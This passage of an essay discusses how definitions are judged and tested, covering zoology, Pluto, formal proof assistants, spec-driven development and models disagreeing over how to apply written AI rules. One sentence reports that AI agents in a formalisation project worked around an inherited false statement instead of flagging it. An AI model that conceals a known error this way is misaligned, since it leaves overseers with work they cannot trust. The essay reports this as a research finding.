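The best reply is that a definition may be unfruitful from the start even though no critic can yet say why. To show that "fish" was unfruitful, a critic would have had to know what gill-breathing vertebrates have in common, which requires studying the animals. A strong enough AI might do that research itself or predict the results, but the judge would then have to check the research, which is much harder than checking a criticism.

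The other view is that use changes the purposes and standards by which people judge a definition, so a good definition can become a bad one. Carnap's account of the whales supports this, since he thinks zoologists changed a rule instead of correcting a mistake. De Benedetto (2023) emphasises that explication replaces a concept that is inadequate for a certain task, so a concept can become inadequate when the task changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that explication has no fixed endpoint.

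In the second half of the twentieth century, many biologists began to require that a group include all the descendants of a common ancestor. *Piscis* doesn't meet this requirement. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so a group that includes lungfish and salmon must also include cows. It seems unfair to blame zoologists who worked before Darwin for this, as they weren't trying to classify animals by descent.

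But someone who thinks use reveals faults rather than creating them has a good answer. Biologists chose descent because it explains why animals share so many properties, and *piscis* was adopted to find groups with many properties in common. By that standard, a classification based on descent may have been better all along, even though nobody knew it.

But the answer doesn't work for every purpose. A fishery manager has no use for a group that includes both salmon and cows. Shapiro and Roberts make the same point with tomatoes, which belong with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology. The continuing dispute about Pluto also comes partly from differing purposes. Margot and colleagues want to group bodies by their effect on their surroundings, while Laurel's Pluto Blog prefers a definition that puts less weight on where a body is. According to Down To Earth's *20 years of being an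 outcast*, Mike Brown, who discovered Eris, replies that any scientific definition that includes Pluto must also include the Moon, which settles the matter only for people who object to calling the Moon a planet.

The two views are easier to separate if we keep the original purpose fixed and add only the new knowledge. Use has revealed a fault if the definition then fails, and has created one if it fails only when we also change the purpose. The vagueness of "cleared the neighbourhood" became a fault only when people wanted to use the definition around other stars. The astronomers in 2006 needed to sort the bodies of the Solar System, and because a factor of a thousand separates Mars from Ceres, any sensible reading of "cleared" gives the same eight planets. By contrast, anyone who had adopted all the fairness definitions in order to satisfy them all would have failed from the first day.

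A critic can partly prepare a judge for changes of purpose with conditional warnings, such as "if you ever want to apply this to other stars, you will have to replace 'the Sun'". The judge can confirm such a warning immediately. But there are as many possible purposes as there are strange cases, and the critic may not know which ones are likely. A head teacher might know that next year the district will use her tardiness records to decide which families get a visit from a social worker. If she tells the critic, it can look for students whom the definition would harm under the new policy, but if she doesn't know either, it can only guess how the records will be used.

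The dispute also affects how to read the invented example of the 100 definitions, in which the judge accepted 60, and 20 of those had holistic defects even though she had a perfect critic. If use only reveals faults, all 20 were already bad when she accepted them, and an AI that could do the missing research and help her check it might have caught some. If use also creates faults, some of the 20 were good when she accepted them, and she was right to do so.

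## Trying a definition out before adopting it

People can use a definition before they adopt it. A mathematician can prove things about a new concept before she publishes it, and a school can apply a new tardiness rule to last year's register without punishing anyone. These trials take much less work with language models, so people may find some holistic defects while the definition is still easy to change.

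### Checking a definition by what it proves

Mathematicians can write definitions and proofs in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. The program can't check whether a definition or theorem means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem about maximums. For the temperature along a metal rod, the theorem means that some point is at least as hot as every other. A careless translation into the formal language might mean only that for every point, some point is at least as hot. That version is trivially true because every point is as hot as itself, but a proof assistant would accept a proof of either one.

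Commelin and Topaz (2023) describe in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* how they dealt with this problem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem by Peter Scholze and a coauthor, which Scholze thought might be his most important. They finished in July 2022.

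The theorem depends on several thousand definitions. One of them is Ext, an operation that takes two mathematical objects and returns a series of groups, numbered from 0. According to the theorem, for certain objects, every group after number 0 is trivial, meaning it contains only zero. If someone had mistakenly defined Ext to always return the trivial group, Lean would have accepted a proof, but that proof would not have established the intended theorem.

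The team wrote down how Ext should behave before anybody had defined it. For example, group 0 should match the structure-preserving maps from one object to the other. Commelin and Topaz call this method spec-driven development, and it has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as a definition or a theorem.
2. Where it makes sense, write a specification, which lists properties that the target should have.
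3. Break the target and its specification into simpler parts.
4. Repeat the process with each part as the new target.

Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing definition or proof, so others on the project could use Ext before it had a definition. Until it had one, they could rely only on the properties in the specification.

The team also collected examples for readers to check. One uses clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. If both objects are twelve-hour clocks, group 1 should be one too. The faulty Ext would have returned the trivial group, so nobody could have proved the example. Commelin and Topaz compare checking examples to deciding that something is a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one. A reader can check the examples much faster than the definition and everything it depends on, although the examples don't prove that the definition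 is right.

Even so, the team had to rewrite Ext. Their definition worked for single objects, but the project later needed one that also worked for sequences of objects, called complexes. The properties they had listed were all about single objects, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

A judge can write a specification for an everyday concept too. Before reading any definition of "lie", she might write that an honest mistake is never a lie, and that whether someone lied never depends on facts the speaker didn't know. The first property rules out "a false statement". The second rules out "a false statement made in order to deceive", because under that definition, whether Ana lied in the shop example depends on a fact she didn't know. But people who think Ana didn't lie would reject the second property, so the judge should get agreement on the specification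 before relying on it.

### How models mistranslate definitions

In early 2025, models could rarely translate a definition into code that a proof assistant would accept. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, tested three models on translating machine learning definitions into code for the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle accepted GPT-4o's translations for 11% of 46 definitions from Wikipedia and 13% of 30 from research papers, compared with 25% of 244 simpler problems. The most common error was using a term without loading the library that defines it. When the researchers loaded the right libraries, the acceptance rate for Wikipedia definitions rose to 35%.

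One of the Wikipedia definitions estimates the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. Each item has a positive score, and the probability is the first item's score divided by the sum of both scores. GPT-4o wrote the formula correctly but didn't load the library for real numbers. It also left out the requirement that scores be positive, so scores of 3 and −1 would give a probability of 1.5. Isabelle would accept this definition even with the right library. Someone who tried to prove that the result always lies between 0 and 1 would have found the missing requirement immediately.

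Errors like this are common. In *FormalMATH* (2025), 83% of the errors in machine-translated problems concerned the conditions.

Models have since become much better at writing code that proof assistants accept. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus translated 340 definitions and theorems from a textbook in one week, while people only spot-checked the most important ones. But proof assistants still accept definitions with the wrong meaning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a definition of "congruent number" that was just the word "True". A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The number 6 is congruent, because a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has that area, but 1 is not. The definition "True" makes every number congruent, so it would pass the test for 6 and fail the test for 1. A specification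 should therefore include non-instances as well as instances.

### Finding wrong definitions through later use

Sometimes people notice that a definition is wrong only when later proofs fail. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents and human experts to translate most of a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's rules lets a reader conclude that something is true of everything after proving it for an arbitrary object. The proof must assume nothing special about that object, since otherwise someone could go from "this number is even" to "every number is even". This condition came at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out.

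Earlier checks missed the mistake. When an agent later tried to prove a theorem that used the rule, it failed repeatedly and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition. Experts spent about six person-months on the whole project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and central theorems.

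Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026), in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, measured how often later use exposes faults in definitions. Five leading models each translated 102 definitions from eight areas of mathematics, twice. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to use these definitions to state 410 later results. A set of definitions failed if even one result needed a revised definition or a workaround, or could not be stated faithfully.

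When the models worked from the textbooks' own wording, only 40% of the sets supported every later result. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 50% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Problems appeared at every stage:

| Later results | Share that ran into a problem |
|---|---|
| Basic properties | 6.4% |
| Exercises and slightly harder properties | 15.0% |
| Intermediate steps towards the main results | 11.3% |
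| Main results | 12.0% |
| Research results | 12.8% |

With more carefully worded definitions, 77.5% of the sets supported everything. But Pan and colleagues had looked at the later results to find cases and assumptions that the textbooks left out, and someone defining a new concept wouldn't have those results yet.

They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to predict which of 80 sets of definitions would work. When it saw only the definitions, it was right 65% of the time, hardly better than the 62% it would have scored by approving everything. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it also saw some basic properties stated using the definitions, without proofs. This extra step cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions.

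The step mostly kept the model from rejecting good definitions. With the basic properties, its wrong rejections fell from 18 of the 50 good sets to about 4, judging by the accuracy figures. The number of faulty sets it caught barely changed, from 21 of 30 to about 22. Adding harder results didn't improve its accuracy further. A short trial may therefore help a judge avoid rejecting good definitions, though the judge may still miss about a quarter of the bad ones.

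Other trials catch faults that AI reviewers overlook. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems with only one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal version of the problem must be wrong. Two AI judges read the versions that failed this test, and both called 17 of them faithful. When the researchers told the judges that Lean had accepted two answers and asked why, both changed their verdicts on all 17. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent reviewed its own work in simulated peer reviews but missed many errors, including slightly wrong definitions, that a human expert later found.

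### Applying the same wording to many cases

Several people or models can test a definition by independently applying the same wording to many cases. Where they disagree, the wording may be unclear. This is useful outside mathematics, where most definitions can't be tested by proving theorems. Unlike Allen's test of "planet" against Wikidata, it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 rules from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models then judged whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with people followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in over 85%. One of the two required a response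 to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the response answers a question about spreadsheets.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response follows the rule, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. Someone testing a definition could read the cases with the highest entropy.

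Judges can disagree because the wording is unclear or because one of them made a mistake. He et al. also had a single model apply each rule in 12 ways, based on how courts read laws. For example, it might read a rule narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose. If reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, the wording is probably unclear.

A second model then reworded five of the rules to reduce the disagreement. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required them to "not promote or condone" these things, and the average entropy over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions didn't think the meaning had changed substantially. But a soup recipe arguably breaks the old rule, because it doesn't oppose anything, and clearly follows the new one. A bland reply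 to someone who praises torture might follow the new rule too. The model may have made the rule clearer by making it less demanding, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a new version does what the rule's author wanted.

Social scientists have long tested definitions in a similar way. They write codebooks, which define categories such as "protest" so that several people can sort newspaper articles or party manifestos consistently. Researchers now often give codebooks to models instead. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman, 2024) recommends checking that a model can follow a codebook at a basic level before measuring its accuracy. Otherwise the model may use its own definition of "protest" instead of the codebook's, much as GPT-4 seems to have used its own definition of "planet".

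In *Introducing HALC* (2025), models applied one set of English-language definitions to party manifestos from several countries. Their agreement with human verdicts was highest for Switzerland, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and noticeably lower for the United States. The wording may not suit American politics, or the human verdicts there may have been less reliable.

This kind of test requires a written definition, and many studies don't publish one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used models to repeat earlier political science studies. Most of those studies had no public codebook, so the researchers reconstructed the definitions from the articles, with help from GPT-5.5.

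### When the judges share a blind spot

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

If several judges' estimates are about equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging *n* of them reduces noise only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five models with *r* = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and five people with *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8.

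Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families when they estimated quantities. Training on similar text is one possible reason.

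These studies mostly used questions with known answers, and models may differ more when they interpret rules. The five models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed, but all five tended to read rules broadly. If people would read a rule narrowly, such models could all misapply it in the same way, and their agreement would make the wording seem clear. Someone testing a definition should therefore have a few of the people who will use it judge some of the same cases, including ones on which the models agree.

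Even complete agreement shows only that the wording is clear. Everybody would agree on how to apply "a student is tardy if her surname has an odd number of letters", but the definition would be useless to a school. Formal trials give better evidence of usefulness, since Pan and colleagues tested whether definitions could support later results. But they took those results from existing textbooks and papers. Before the nineteenth century, someone could have tried both definitions of a prime number on every theorem about whole numbers without learning which would work better in larger number systems.

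Testing a definition on old cases also misses how people will react to it. Suppose a school starts sending a social worker to the family of any student who is tardy ten times. Teachers who dislike the policy may stop recording short delays, and students may rush to homeroom for the bell and then leave to fetch their books. Last year's register can't show these reactions because the policy didn't exist yet. A model could suggest possible reactions in advance, but the school would still have to find out which ones happen.

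### Adopting a definition for a limited time

A judge can adopt a definition provisionally, for a stated purpose, and set a date to review it, rather than accept or reject it once and for all. She then has to decide whether it is good enough to use until that date and whether she would notice if it went wrong. This is easier than deciding whether it will ever prove inadequate.

Pan and colleagues propose a version of this for formal mathematics. After each batch of new results, a model judges whether the definitions will support future work, and an agent revises them if they won't. Early reviews matter most because there is less to redo. In the logic textbook project, agents that inherited a false statement tended to work around it instead of correcting it, and experts then had to undo everything that depended on it. People also work around bad rules, as when a teacher quietly ignores one.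 If a review is scheduled for a fixed date, someone is responsible for asking whether the rule itself is the problem.

A definition is easier to try out if it is easy to replace. When the Liquid Tensor Experiment team rewrote its definition of Ext, proofs that relied only on Ext's listed properties could stay as they were. A school can similarly have its other policies refer to "tardy, as defined in the attendance policy" instead of repeating "after the 8:25 bell". If staff record arrival times as well as who was tardy, a head teacher can also see how last term would have looked under a different rule.

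Whoever adopts a definition should write down what it is for, which odd cases they have knowingly accepted, and what would count as failure. He et al. point out that legislatures leave records of their deliberations, which help courts interpret a law, while the written rules for AI systems have no such record. At the review, a model could compare the year's cases with the list and pick out the ones nobody expected.

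Adopting a definition provisionally has drawbacks. If a government changes its definition of poverty every few years, it can't easily tell whether poverty is falling, unless it kept the data needed to recalculate the old figures. People who lose a benefit under a trial definition may suffer harm that a later revision doesn't undo. And some uses of a concept take much longer to appear than any organisation would wait. Mathematicians had studied the ellipse for about 1,800 years before Kepler used it to describe planetary orbits, so a lack of results by the review date shouldn't be enough to abandon a concept that takes little effort to keep.
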